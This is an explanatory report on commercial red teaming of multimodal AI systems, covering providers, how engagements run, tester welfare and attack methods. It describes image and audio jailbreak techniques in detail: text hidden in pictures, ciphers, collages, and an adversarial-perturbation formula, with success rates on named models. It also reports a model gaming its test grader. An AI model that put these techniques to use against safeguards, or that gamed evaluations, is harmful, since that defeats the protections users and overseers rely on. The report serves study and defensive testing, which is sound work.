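# Paid red teaming of multimodal AI: methods, bias audits, coverage and the independence of testers

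## What is red teaming as a service, and who provides it?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, as an adversary or a careless user might, to find its weaknesses. Armies test their own plans this way, and security specialists test computer networks. Since about 2022, AI developers have done the same to chatbots, image generators and voice assistants, often with outside help. In red teaming as a service, an outside body does the work under an agreement. The customer gives the testers access to a system, and the testers attack it and report the failures they find. The customer is usually the system's developer, but a company that builds a product on someone else's model can also buy the service.

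### From war games to image generators

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research body, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to as early as the 1960s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Defense Department set up standing red team units, and the US Army began to train officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

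Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Red teaming in this older sense is related to penetration testing, in which experts look for exploitable holes in a defined target, but it is broader. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes the team as examining an organisation's people and procedures along with its technology, so that an employee who falls for a forged email matters as much as a software bug.

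AI developers then broadened what counts as a failure. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and later began looking for offensive and false content as well. In 2022 Google DeepMind used one language model to write test cases that exposed bad behaviour in another, and OpenAI had experts test DALL·E 2, an image generator, for bias, harassment, disinformation and explicit images. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to write prompts that drew harmful answers and let them decide what "harmful" meant. In October 2023 an executive order from the Biden administration defined AI red teaming as a search for flaws that include "harmful or discriminatory outputs". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the order is no longer in force, but the broader meaning is still in use.

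Many of these failures can occur without an attack, as when someone asks for a picture of a chief executive and gets a white man every time. Some security professionals therefore object to calling the search for such failures red teaming. One told Singh and colleagues that peers respond to work on fairness and transparency by saying "that's not really red-teaming". Majumdar and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint, that AI developers have made the practice too narrow by testing the model and neglecting the product around it, the people who run it and the decision to build it at all. Both complaints seem fair. Testers now look for more kinds of failure, but in a smaller part of the system. Readers who are told that a product "has been red-teamed" still don't know which failures the testers looked for or which part of the system they tested.

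CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found at a workshop in December 2024 that practitioners had no agreed best practices. Many also used "red teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means finding out what a system can do, whether or not that counts as a failure. CSET adds that red teaming, however defined, can prove that a weakness exists but never that there is none.

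### How a multimodal system works

A multimodal system takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound or video. Most current products are built around a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software cuts each sentence into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers, which the model then processes.

An encoder does the same job for other media. A typical image encoder divides a photograph into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, and an audio encoder does this with short slices of sound. In *Stress-testing multimodal AI applications is a new frontier for red teams*, a marketing article for IBM, Owen-Jackson explains that these lists, called embeddings, capture meanings and relationships, and that further encoders align the different kinds of data. A photograph of a dog and the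 word "dog" should end up with similar numbers. The language model can then process the photograph and the user's typed question as one sequence.

Images, video and speech often come from programs separate from the language model. The language model may write a description for an image or video generator, or an answer that a speech generator reads aloud. Some models produce some of these outputs directly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, takes in speech and produces speech without a separate speech generator.

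Each kind of input gives testers another way to attack a model, and each kind of output can cause its own sort of harm. A filter that checks only typed words will miss an instruction written inside a photograph. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases from outside testing. Testers of GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of the DALL·E generators found that some "visual synonyms", words for things that look like the forbidden thing, got past the defences against sexual images. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

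### Three services and the question each one answers

Sellers tend to bundle several services together. Adversa AI's *Continuous AI red teaming for generative AI* advertises a single platform for text, images, audio and video that combines threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how), vulnerability assessment and simulated attacks. It lists bias alongside hidden instructions and deepfakes as a danger. OECD's *AI red team service*, a catalogue entry, describes an offer that runs from a system's design to its daily operation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts the catalogue but does not vet its entries. Pages like these are evidence only of what firms offer. The bundles usually contain three different services.

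Adversarial testing checks whether anyone can get a system to do what it should not. Testers search for inputs that produce a harmful or forbidden output. For example, they might find a single oddly worded request that makes an image generator produce a violent picture. An input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse is called a jailbreak.

Vulnerability analysis starts from a successful attack and asks why it worked, how reliably it works, how serious it is and what would fix it. The request might succeed only once in fifty tries, or only in Portuguese. If the filter never checked the finished image, retraining the model would be the wrong fix. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how their company, Scale AI, judges seriousness by scoring the user's request and the model's response separately,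 then considering the two scores together.

A bias audit tests whether a system treats groups of people differently when the inputs are comparable. An auditor might request a thousand pictures of "a doctor" and count who appears in them, or have speakers with different accents read the same sentences to a voice assistant and compare the errors. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) lists race, age, gender, religion and socioeconomic status among the attributes that such audits cover. It also traces the method to government economists, who developed the first audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing.

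A single forbidden picture is enough to count as a finding, but testers need many pictures to compare before a picture of a male doctor can be evidence of bias. This difference is easy to miss because developers also ask red teams to look for bias. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, include "bias and fairness" among the areas that OpenAI's outside testers may explore. A developer's report that testers "looked at bias" may therefore mean only that several experts tried some prompts, without measuring bias.

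### Who does the testing

**Security firms** come closest to traditional red teaming. Adversa AI sells automated attacks to companies that build or use the systems under test. IBM promotes red teaming for multimodal products and also sells AI software and consulting. Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh, relies heavily on people. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and it runs a public Arena where anyone can compete to break a model's rules. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes for its October 2026 contest on prompt injection, in which a system follows instructions hidden in material it processes, such as a web page or a picture.

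About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, and the best performer on its first version was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan invites top performers to join paid work for clients. It also runs private arenas for developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that are running without their usual safeguards.

**Data-labelling firms** also offer red teaming, though their main business is supplying developers with large amounts of human work, such as describing images, rating answers and writing examples for models to learn from. The same workers can write attacks and grade the results. Scale AI, the best-known of these firms, sells developers both red teaming and training data; in the cyber tests that Oathout and colleagues describe, which involved code and text rather than images or sound, specialists judged whether what the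 model had built was dangerous.

Testers at outsourcing firms may see the job differently from its critics. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), they described their work as simulated attacks aimed at technical risks. Another participant compared red teaming to content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media. The comparison fits Singh and colleagues' account, in which platforms outsourced moderation to low-cost crowdworkers before AI developers drew on the same methods. It also fits Majumdar and colleagues' warning that long exposure to harmful material can injure testers.

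**Non-profit evaluators** rely largely on grants and donations, and most have little to sell besides evaluations, though a developer may pay for a particular project or supply the computing time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the most prominent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 METR carried out the first embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside a developer's premises and systems under agreed terms. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research did another at OpenAI. Both assessments concerned the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and the developers' internal practices. Neither tested an image or voice product, and contracts for testing those are rarely public.

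Humane Intelligence, another non-profit, works with larger crowds. In August 2023 it helped run a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where participants looked for 21 kinds of flaw, including bias, in models from eight developers.

**Government institutes** are publicly funded and sell nothing. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building its team since November 2023. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits the two institutes with finding problems before release that developers then fixed. Nine countries and the European Union also pool methods through the International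 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* in 2026. As with METR, most of this work concerns frontier models in general.

Developers also recruit people directly. OpenAI calls on individual experts and academic groups as well as firms. Microsoft has an External Red Team Alliance of universities, researchers and regional specialists. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) presents the alliance as a way to find emerging risks.

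The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, says that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that three competing developers had all used the same firm, Irregular.

### What "third party" means

Almost every provider described so far is called a "third party" somewhere, but the phrase has two incompatible meanings. Hartmann and colleagues borrow a scheme in which a developer's own staff are the first party, its contractors are the second, and only people with no contract (independent researchers, journalists, regulators, campaign groups and users) are the third. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) divides the field in much the same way and places both the UK institute and OpenAI's network of outside testers in the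 second party.

The Frontier Model Forum uses "third party" for assessors whom developers engage, but Hartmann and colleagues call these assessors second parties. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* uses "third party" for evaluators with access like an employee's. Brundage and colleagues use it both for those who see only public products and for those who work under individually negotiated contracts.

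The ambiguity matters most to people without a contract. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted "safe harbors", promises of legal and technical protection, for third-party evaluators. Testers working in OpenAI's offices already have permission to be there, but a student who finds that a public image generator will turn photographs of classmates into nudes has no such protection and, as Longpre points out, may not know where to report it.

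A clearer question is whether the tester has an agreement with the developer. A *contracted tester* is an outside person or body that tests under such an agreement, paid or not. METR was one in its work with OpenAI, and so is a government institute that tests a model before release on terms agreed with its developer. An *unaffiliated tester* is an outsider who tests without any agreement. These labels apply to a particular piece of work, so a university laboratory in Microsoft's alliance is a contracted tester there but an unaffiliated one when it probes a rival's public chatbot. Contestants in Gray Swan's public Arena are harder to classify, but they are closer to contracted testers because they compete under set rules for developers' prize money.

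## How is a paid red-team engagement run?

Few contracts are public, so the fullest accounts of how an engagement runs come from OpenAI, which has described its outside testing in papers, contract excerpts and "system cards", the safety documents it publishes with new models. The contract excerpts cover safety assessments of frontier models before release, so they are only a rough guide to the contract a company would sign to have its voice assistant tested.

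Singh and colleagues found that most red teaming of generative AI has four steps. Organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the evidence to fix the model and test later models. A paid engagement also needs an agreed scope at the start and, at the end, a report the customer can act on.

### Agreeing on what to test

The customer and the testers first settle which product they are testing and whose behaviour worries them. Ahmad and colleagues, describing OpenAI's practice, suggest asking of each area "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For a voice assistant, one risk might be that a fraudster uses it to imitate somebody's daughter. Testing for this takes someone who will spend days getting round a filter. Another might be that a lonely teenager comes to depend on the assistant. No attacker is involved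 in that case, so testers hold long and fairly ordinary conversations with it.

OpenAI staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they know the model and have seen its early results. Outside testers then add to the list or refine it. This saves time, but it also lets the developer set the agenda based on its own view of the risks.

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, OpenAI (2026) asks evaluators to state whether they are testing what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. A test of safeguards should match the attacker's skill, tools and budget. In the playbook's cybersecurity example, experts at Britain's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, then built software that reapplied it at each turn of a conversation. Testing with only simple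 prompts could have shown that the safeguards held against simple attackers, but not against more capable ones. OpenAI also warns that an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look more likely or more serious than it is.

Which attackers testers focus on depends partly on who will have access to the product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) advises testers to concentrate on sophisticated attackers if a model has limited distribution, and to also consider what unskilled users can achieve through persistence if it is widely used.

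Testers also need a list of harms. The Forum recommends giving them the developer's content rules and its record of known weaknesses, so that they don't spend paid time finding the same weaknesses again. A fixed list makes results easier to compare between versions, but testers who keep to it will miss harms that aren't on it. OpenAI uses both fixed lists and open-ended exploration. According to Ahmad and colleagues, open-ended testing of DALL·E 3 uncovered gaps in its defences against misleading pictures, sexual content and images of self-harm.

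### Choosing a version of the system

What testers can learn depends on which version of the model they can access. An early snapshot without safeguards shows what the model can do while the developer can still change its training, but it is awkward to use and the findings may not apply to the finished product. Once the developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, testers can check those refusals. A nearly finished version lets them attack the surrounding filters as well, but it may still lack the monitoring and account bans of a live service. The released product has all of these safeguards, but the public already has access to it.

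The Frontier Model Forum suggests that adversarial testers should face representative safeguards, since the aim is to learn whether the real defences fail. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI reports that outside organisations tested for biological and cyber risks both with and without safeguards. Some experts used "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI trains to answer any request, however harmful. Where the budget allows, testing both ways seems best, because the difference between the results shows how much the safeguards contribute. The customer then needs to take security precautions, since a leaked model without safeguards would help people who want to misuse it.

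Testers also need access to the system. An API lets them send thousands of requests automatically, while the ordinary app shows them what users will see. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several answers side by side so testers can compare them.

### Choosing the testers

Internal teams can start early and see trade secrets. Outside testers bring knowledge the developer lacks, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that these testers' independence makes the results easier to trust. OpenAI looks for different expertise depending on the product. For GPT-4, a language model, it gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL·E 3, it put more weight on experience with misleading images and with bias in who appears in images. Languages, nationality, age and education also affect the choice of testers.

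Developers hire some experts for work other than red teaming. OpenAI separates red teaming from "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists try realistic tasks and fill in surveys about how much the model helped. A biologist who scores how useful a model is to a novice is measuring a capability and may never try to break a safeguard.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, as money or free use of its models, and says that this never depends on the result. Some assessors decline the payment. Early access may give even unpaid testers a head start in their own research or business.

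### Attacking by hand and by machine

Most large engagements now use both human testers and automated programs. People are good at noticing what is odd about an answer and changing their approach, while programs can try thousands of inputs and do so again each time the developer changes the model. Often, people find the first examples and a language model writes variations on them.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a red-team engagement for the image generator built into GPT-4o. Testers from OpenAI's own network and from Scale AI attacked it by hand. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test, then used software to write thousands more test cases from its content rules. With all safeguards on, the system avoided a forbidden output in 97.1% of the cases based on human attacks and 97.5% of the machine-written ones. OpenAI said the similar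 results gave it "additional confidence" that its rules were working consistently.

The figure was only 93.2% on additional prompts modelled on real use. Two sets of attacks can evidently produce similar results and still be easier than what users send.

### From a successful attack to a diagnosis

OpenAI asks testers to record each finding in a set form that includes the prompt and output, the type of harm, a risk level, and notes on how they chose that level. Triage then removes duplicates and attacks that nobody can repeat, and ranks the rest by urgency. Ahmad and colleagues say it is also difficult to decide whether a finding breaks an existing rule. If no rule covers it, the developer must write one or change how it wants the model to behave. Testers and developers do not always agree about what is acceptable.

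Vulnerability analysis starts with the remaining findings. In an invented example, a shopping assistant accepts typed questions and photographs. A tester writes a note asking for a phone script that would trick a pensioner into revealing her bank password, photographs the note, and types "Please do what this note asks." The assistant writes the script, but a filter blocks the same request when the tester types it directly.

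The analyst repeats the attack 20 times without changing anything, because a language model's output is partly random and the model may refuse the next time. The attack works in 14 of the 20 repeats, or 70%. With so few repeats, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The developer still has reason to worry, because at a 70% success rate, an attacker who makes three independent attempts will succeed at least once in about 97% of cases.

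To locate the fault, the analyst changes one thing at a time. A photographed note asking for three uses of vinegar gets a sensible answer, which confirms that the model can read the handwriting. The analyst then sees in the developer's logs that the filter received only the typed sentence, which was harmless, and let it through. Next, the analyst types the forbidden request into a test version with the filter off, and the model complies in 15 of 20 tries. The system therefore has two faults. The filter does not check words inside pictures, and the model's training gives little protection once a request gets past the filter. A tester with only the public app could have guessed this but would have struggled to confirm it.

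The analyst rates the severity as high because the attack needs no skill, works most of the time and is open to anyone with the app. The analyst does not rate it as critical because a determined fraudster could write such a script unaided. A lower success rate would not necessarily have changed the rating. OpenAI makes a similar point about capability tests in its playbook, which warns that a rare success can still matter if an attacker is able to keep trying.

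Some outputs need a specialist to rate them. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports asking a bioweapons expert to examine diagrams that the image generator had produced in response to dangerous requests. The expert judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI then applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability.

The same card shows how a developer can locate faults by layer. In 3,112 attempts with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, the standard version generated 685. On its own, the prompt filter would have caught 529 of these and the image filter 598. Together they caught 658 and missed 27. A slower "thinking" version generated forbidden pictures much less often, 464 times in 6,944 attempts, but the filters missed 58 of them. The final rates of safe outcomes were almost identical, 99.1% and 99.2%, but the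 remedies differ. It would help engineers to examine why the standard version generates so many forbidden pictures, and why the filters miss a larger share of those from the thinking version.

### Report, repair and retest

A useful report describes the test closely enough for a reader to judge it. Under OpenAI's playbook, the report should cover the claim under test, the exact system and safeguards, the tasks, the methods, the time and money spent, and the checks for misleading results. Those checks can greatly change a headline figure. When METR tested GPT-5.4 on long tasks, the model at first appeared able to handle work that takes a person about 13 hours. After reviewers threw out successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR was testing a frontier model's capability, but a faulty grader can produce equally misleading results about an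 image filter.

The Frontier Model Forum wants testers to state their uncertainties and explain what the failures mean taken together, in terms the developer can act on. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a detailed account of a new jailbreak can help people misuse the system. OpenAI's contracts require testers to get the company's written approval before publishing.

In the invented case, the developer adds software that extracts any words from a picture and passes them to the filter, because blocking the wording on the note would stop little besides that note. The original attack now fails 20 times out of 20, although that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The analyst then tries variants. Printed text, a tilted photograph and a note in Portuguese all fail, but splitting the request between two photographs works in 11 of 20 tries because the filter checks each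 picture separately. If the analyst had retested only the original photograph, the developer would have closed the case without fixing this weakness.

The developer changes the filter again so that it checks all the words in a conversation together. This time the analyst repeats every earlier attack and adds 200 harmless photographs of menus, road signs and medicine labels to see whether the filter wrongly blocks them.

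In tests of GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI compared the filters alone with the filters plus a chat model that could refuse requests. On the cases from human testers, the chat model's refusals cut forbidden outputs from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the share of acceptable requests wrongly refused from 5.9% to 14.4%.

Developers can turn good findings into tests that they can repeat after the engagement ends. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' own. A GPT-4 classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then checked whether the language model that handles requests before the image generator had refused each bad request or rewritten it safely. Developers can run such a test cheaply on every new version.

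Rerunning a fixed set of adversarial prompts mainly catches old weaknesses that have come back. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* compares new and old models on one such set. Forbidden images got past the safeguards in 1.09% of cases for one of the new models and 1.64% for the old one, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI cautions that the findings apply to that set and to the versions it tested. The developer still needs inventive testers to find attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

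### Testing a voice model in 2024 and in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an unusually full account of outside testing of a voice product. More than 100 external testers took part between early March and late June 2024. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages.

| Phase | Testers | What they tested | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development; sound and text in and out | Single exchanges, internal tool |
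| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards; images added as input | Single exchanges and longer conversations, internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Candidate versions with better safeguards; images added as output | Longer conversations, internal tool |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates; sound and video in, sound out | Real-time conversations in the iPhone app |

The phases add up to 170 tester places, so some people may have tested in more than one. The phases follow the order of the access choices described above, starting with a rough model that OpenAI could still change and ending with one close to the product.

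In rare cases during testing, the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI responded by training the model on examples spoken in approved voices and adding a classifier that checks the output as the model produces it and ends the conversation if the voice deviates from the approved one. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. It also ended some conversations unnecessarily, and OpenAI named conversations in languages other than English as the area to improve. The results are reassuring about the cases tested, but OpenAI chose those cases, built the safeguards and scored the results itself.

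OpenAI reused some of the testers' recordings to check its safeguards against a wider range of voices. It also converted existing written tests into speech with a voice generator to get a large supply of spoken questions at little cost. OpenAI says that tests with synthetic speech may miss intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. These are good reasons to have a final phase in which people use the app.

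Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers a newer pair of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. Internal and external testers first attacked a version without safety training, to set a baseline, and then did two more rounds as OpenAI improved the models. In every round, they worked without the surrounding filters. Their tests covered child-like voices, impersonation, scams, emotional reliance and distorted sound, among other things. Because of the early results, OpenAI concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm; the models already complied with its rules on voice cloning and impersonation. The card describes testing "across languages" but does not give the number of testers or languages.

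The 2026 image cards give customers and regulators less information about outside testers than was available for GPT-4o's voice in 2024. Apart from the bioweapons expert, the card for Images 2.0 describes only automated tests. The card for Images 2.5 describes no external red team, though OpenAI may have used one without mentioning it.

### Protecting the testers

Testers who get a system to produce horrible material have to see or hear it, and often have to imagine it first. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the work different from content moderation, because a red teamer may spend hours playing a racist or an abuser to get the material, while a moderator judges what somebody else has made. They cite earlier research in which testers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and felt worse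 about themselves the better they were at the job.

Knowing that the victim is not real only partly protects testers. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she did not exist, and they reacted more strongly when they could see and hear her than when they could only read her words. Realistic images and voices therefore seem likely to be harder on testers than text. It is unclear how many testers are harmed, and those in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

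Ahmad and colleagues call for mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, and warn that members of marginalised groups face particular risks. Automated attacks can also reduce the time that people spend looking at disturbing outputs. Pendse and colleagues add practices from other professions:

- Actors step out of a role deliberately and talk about it afterwards. Testers could use separate accounts for attacks and hold regular debriefings.
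- Social workers avoid exhaustion by varying their caseloads, and managers could vary testers' assignments in the same way.
- Conflict photographers treat disturbing footage like radiation, watching for signs that they have had too large a dose.
- News organisations employ staff who recognise distress in their own trade. Developers could hire current or former red teamers to do this.

The case for these measures rests on analogy, but most of them cost little. Confidentiality is a harder problem because testers who sign non-disclosure agreements may be afraid to discuss the work with anyone. Pendse and colleagues suggest that these agreements may not cover a tester's feelings about the job, and a contract could state this explicitly.

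Contract workers may not get health insurance through the job, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* notes that volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support that organisers choose to provide. The contract should specify who pays for counselling and for how long. Content moderators have reported mental health problems long after their work ended, so support should continue after testing ends.

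## How do testers attack systems that handle images, sound and video?

The hypothetical shopping assistant followed instructions in a photographed note because its filter checked only typed words. Many attacks on real systems exploit the same gap. A model trained to refuse a typed request may not refuse the same request when someone writes it on paper, says it aloud or draws it.

### Why pictures and sound get past safety training

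Language models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly from typed examples. When a developer adds an image encoder, the model learns to read and describe pictures, but it may not learn to refuse harmful requests that appear in them. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) traces this explanation to Wei and colleagues, who used the term "mismatched generalization" for safety training that does not extend to everything a model can do. Zong and colleagues later confirmed that safety training on text alone is not enough for models that also process images.

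*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) compares the numbers that one open model, Qwen2-VL, uses to represent pieces of an image with those it uses to represent unsafe concepts. The two were consistently less similar in successful attacks than in failed ones. The model evidently processed the images in successful attacks well enough to act on them, but did not connect them to what it had learned to refuse.

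The attack depends on how the attacker builds the picture, not on any picture distracting the model. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, using 313 harmful requests with fixed wording. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the requests on their own, to none of them alongside an unrelated, harmless picture, and to 28.4% alongside an attack image.

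### Text and meanings hidden in pictures

The simplest attack writes the harmful request as text in an image and pairs the image with a harmless typed sentence. Researchers published a well-known version, FigStep, in 2023, and it now usually fails against many leading models. Chen and colleagues got harmful answers at most 1% of the time from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 73% of the time from a small open model, GLM-4.1V-Thinking. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 1.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

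Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*. FigStep worked on 33.0% of requests at the first attempt and 45.9% within five. Both teams drew their requests from HarmBench, a public collection, so the gap presumably comes from how they built the images, worded the typed part or judged the answers. A customer still has reason to have this weakness tested, even if the supplier says it is an old one.

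Attackers can also disguise the text, such as by mirroring or encoding it, and tell the model how to restore it. Chen and colleagues found that this worked on more than 80% of requests to GPT-4o but no more than 2% of those to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 75.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same developer as Sonnet, and 4.5% for GPT-5.2. The studies used different requests, but results this uneven are a good reason to test the exact model a product uses.

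A subtler approach splits the request, so that the typed part looks harmless and the picture supplies what is missing. Azulay and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

- A cipher spells out the request in symbols, and a second picture contains the key.
- A harmless object takes the place of a dangerous one in a scene that makes clear what belongs there.
- Harmless words replace dangerous ones on something recognisable, such as a book cover.
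- A visual riddle has the forbidden idea as its answer.

They compared each method with a typed equivalent. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer when the attacker was allowed several attempts, first for the typed version and then for the picture version.

| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 10.7 / 40.9 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 89.3 / 97.5 | 84.9 / 87.4 |
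| Replaced object | 8.1 / 4.1 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 39.0 / 41.1 |
| Replaced words | 8.1 / 12.9 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 39.0 / 58.1 |
| Riddle | 39.6 / 13.8 | 24.5 / 13.2 | 67.9 / 52.2 | 62.3 / 38.4 |

Attacks worked better as pictures than as text in only seven of the 16 comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the cipher in text but not in an image, whereas typed riddles worked better than drawn ones on all four models. Azulay and colleagues think the drawn riddles were often too ambiguous, because the models misunderstood them more often than the typed ones.

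A failed attack may show only that the model could not read the picture. In *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026), text disguised in an image worked on 97.8% of requests to GPT-4o and none to LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that could not turn the image back into readable text. Customers who move to a more capable model should repeat image attacks that failed on the old one.

Another attack breaks a request into parts and scatters them across the panels of a collage. Chen and colleagues found that it succeeded about 30% of the time on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tested what made it work. Making the distracting panels more varied had no detectable effect. Replacing panels related to the request with similar panels related to other requests lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points on one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, but they found no significant effect on the other four main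 models.

Two versions of the collage with different padding and borders also had success rates 19 points apart on Gemma-3-4B, another open model. Such small details can mislead an analyst who retests a repaired system, since an attack might fail only because the new image has a different margin.

### Small changes found by optimisation

An attacker can leave the visible content of a picture almost unchanged and still alter what a model makes of it. A computer finds the change by solving this problem:

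**d\* = arg max p(y | x + d, t), subject to ‖d‖∞ ≤ e**

Here x is the original picture, written as a list of values between 0 and 1 that give the brightness of each colour in each pixel. The change, d, is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to x. The typed text is t, and y is the output the attacker wants, such as the opening words of a harmful answer. The expression p(y | x + d, t) is the probability that the model produces y given the altered picture and the text.

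The symbol ‖d‖∞ means the largest change to any single value, in either direction. The condition therefore keeps every value within a small limit, e, of the original. "Arg max" gives the change, d\*, that makes the probability as high as possible. Wang and colleagues give an equivalent formula in which the attacker may also alter the text. For sound, x is the list of numbers that make up a recording.

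Attackers who have the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the probability of the output they want. They change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this probability, cut any change larger than the limit e back to e, and repeat. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) explains that images suit this method better than text because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, while text can only change from one word to another.

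Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models, so attackers optimise a picture on open models and hope that it also fools the closed ones. They often try to make a model treat one picture as similar to another. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all described an altered photograph of a panda as showing a dog.

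*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a larger test, with 1,000 pairs of pictures and five closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average. This rate depends on how closely the model's description must match the target picture. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which covers a different attack and slightly older models, the best method succeeded only 3.3% to 15.0% of the time under a strict threshold.

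The weakness that makes a model mistake a panda for a dog could also let a forbidden picture pass a moderation system, although the mistake itself is not a jailbreak. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) includes image moderation failures in its tests. Its attack rates apply only to the models and settings tested.

Optimised images can also act as jailbreaks. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) gives average success rates of 17.0% on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. On GPT-4o, the rate for requests from the StrongREJECT collection was 15.2%, while Chen and colleagues used disguised text to exceed 80% on requests from the same collection. The teams used different judges, but the gap is wide. Most customers should probably test simple tricks such as disguised text first, since they require no mathematics and anyone can use them.

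### Speech, background sound and video

A model that processes speech directly receives information that a transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's tone, accent and speed, and any echo or traffic noise. Testers therefore record the same request in different voices and conditions to see whether the model still refuses. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o described anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions while the model was speaking could weaken its safety behaviour.

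Testers can also split a request between text and sound. A typed question about "this sound" may be harmless on its own but mean something else if the recording is of an explosion. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, built attacks of this kind from both speech and environmental sounds.

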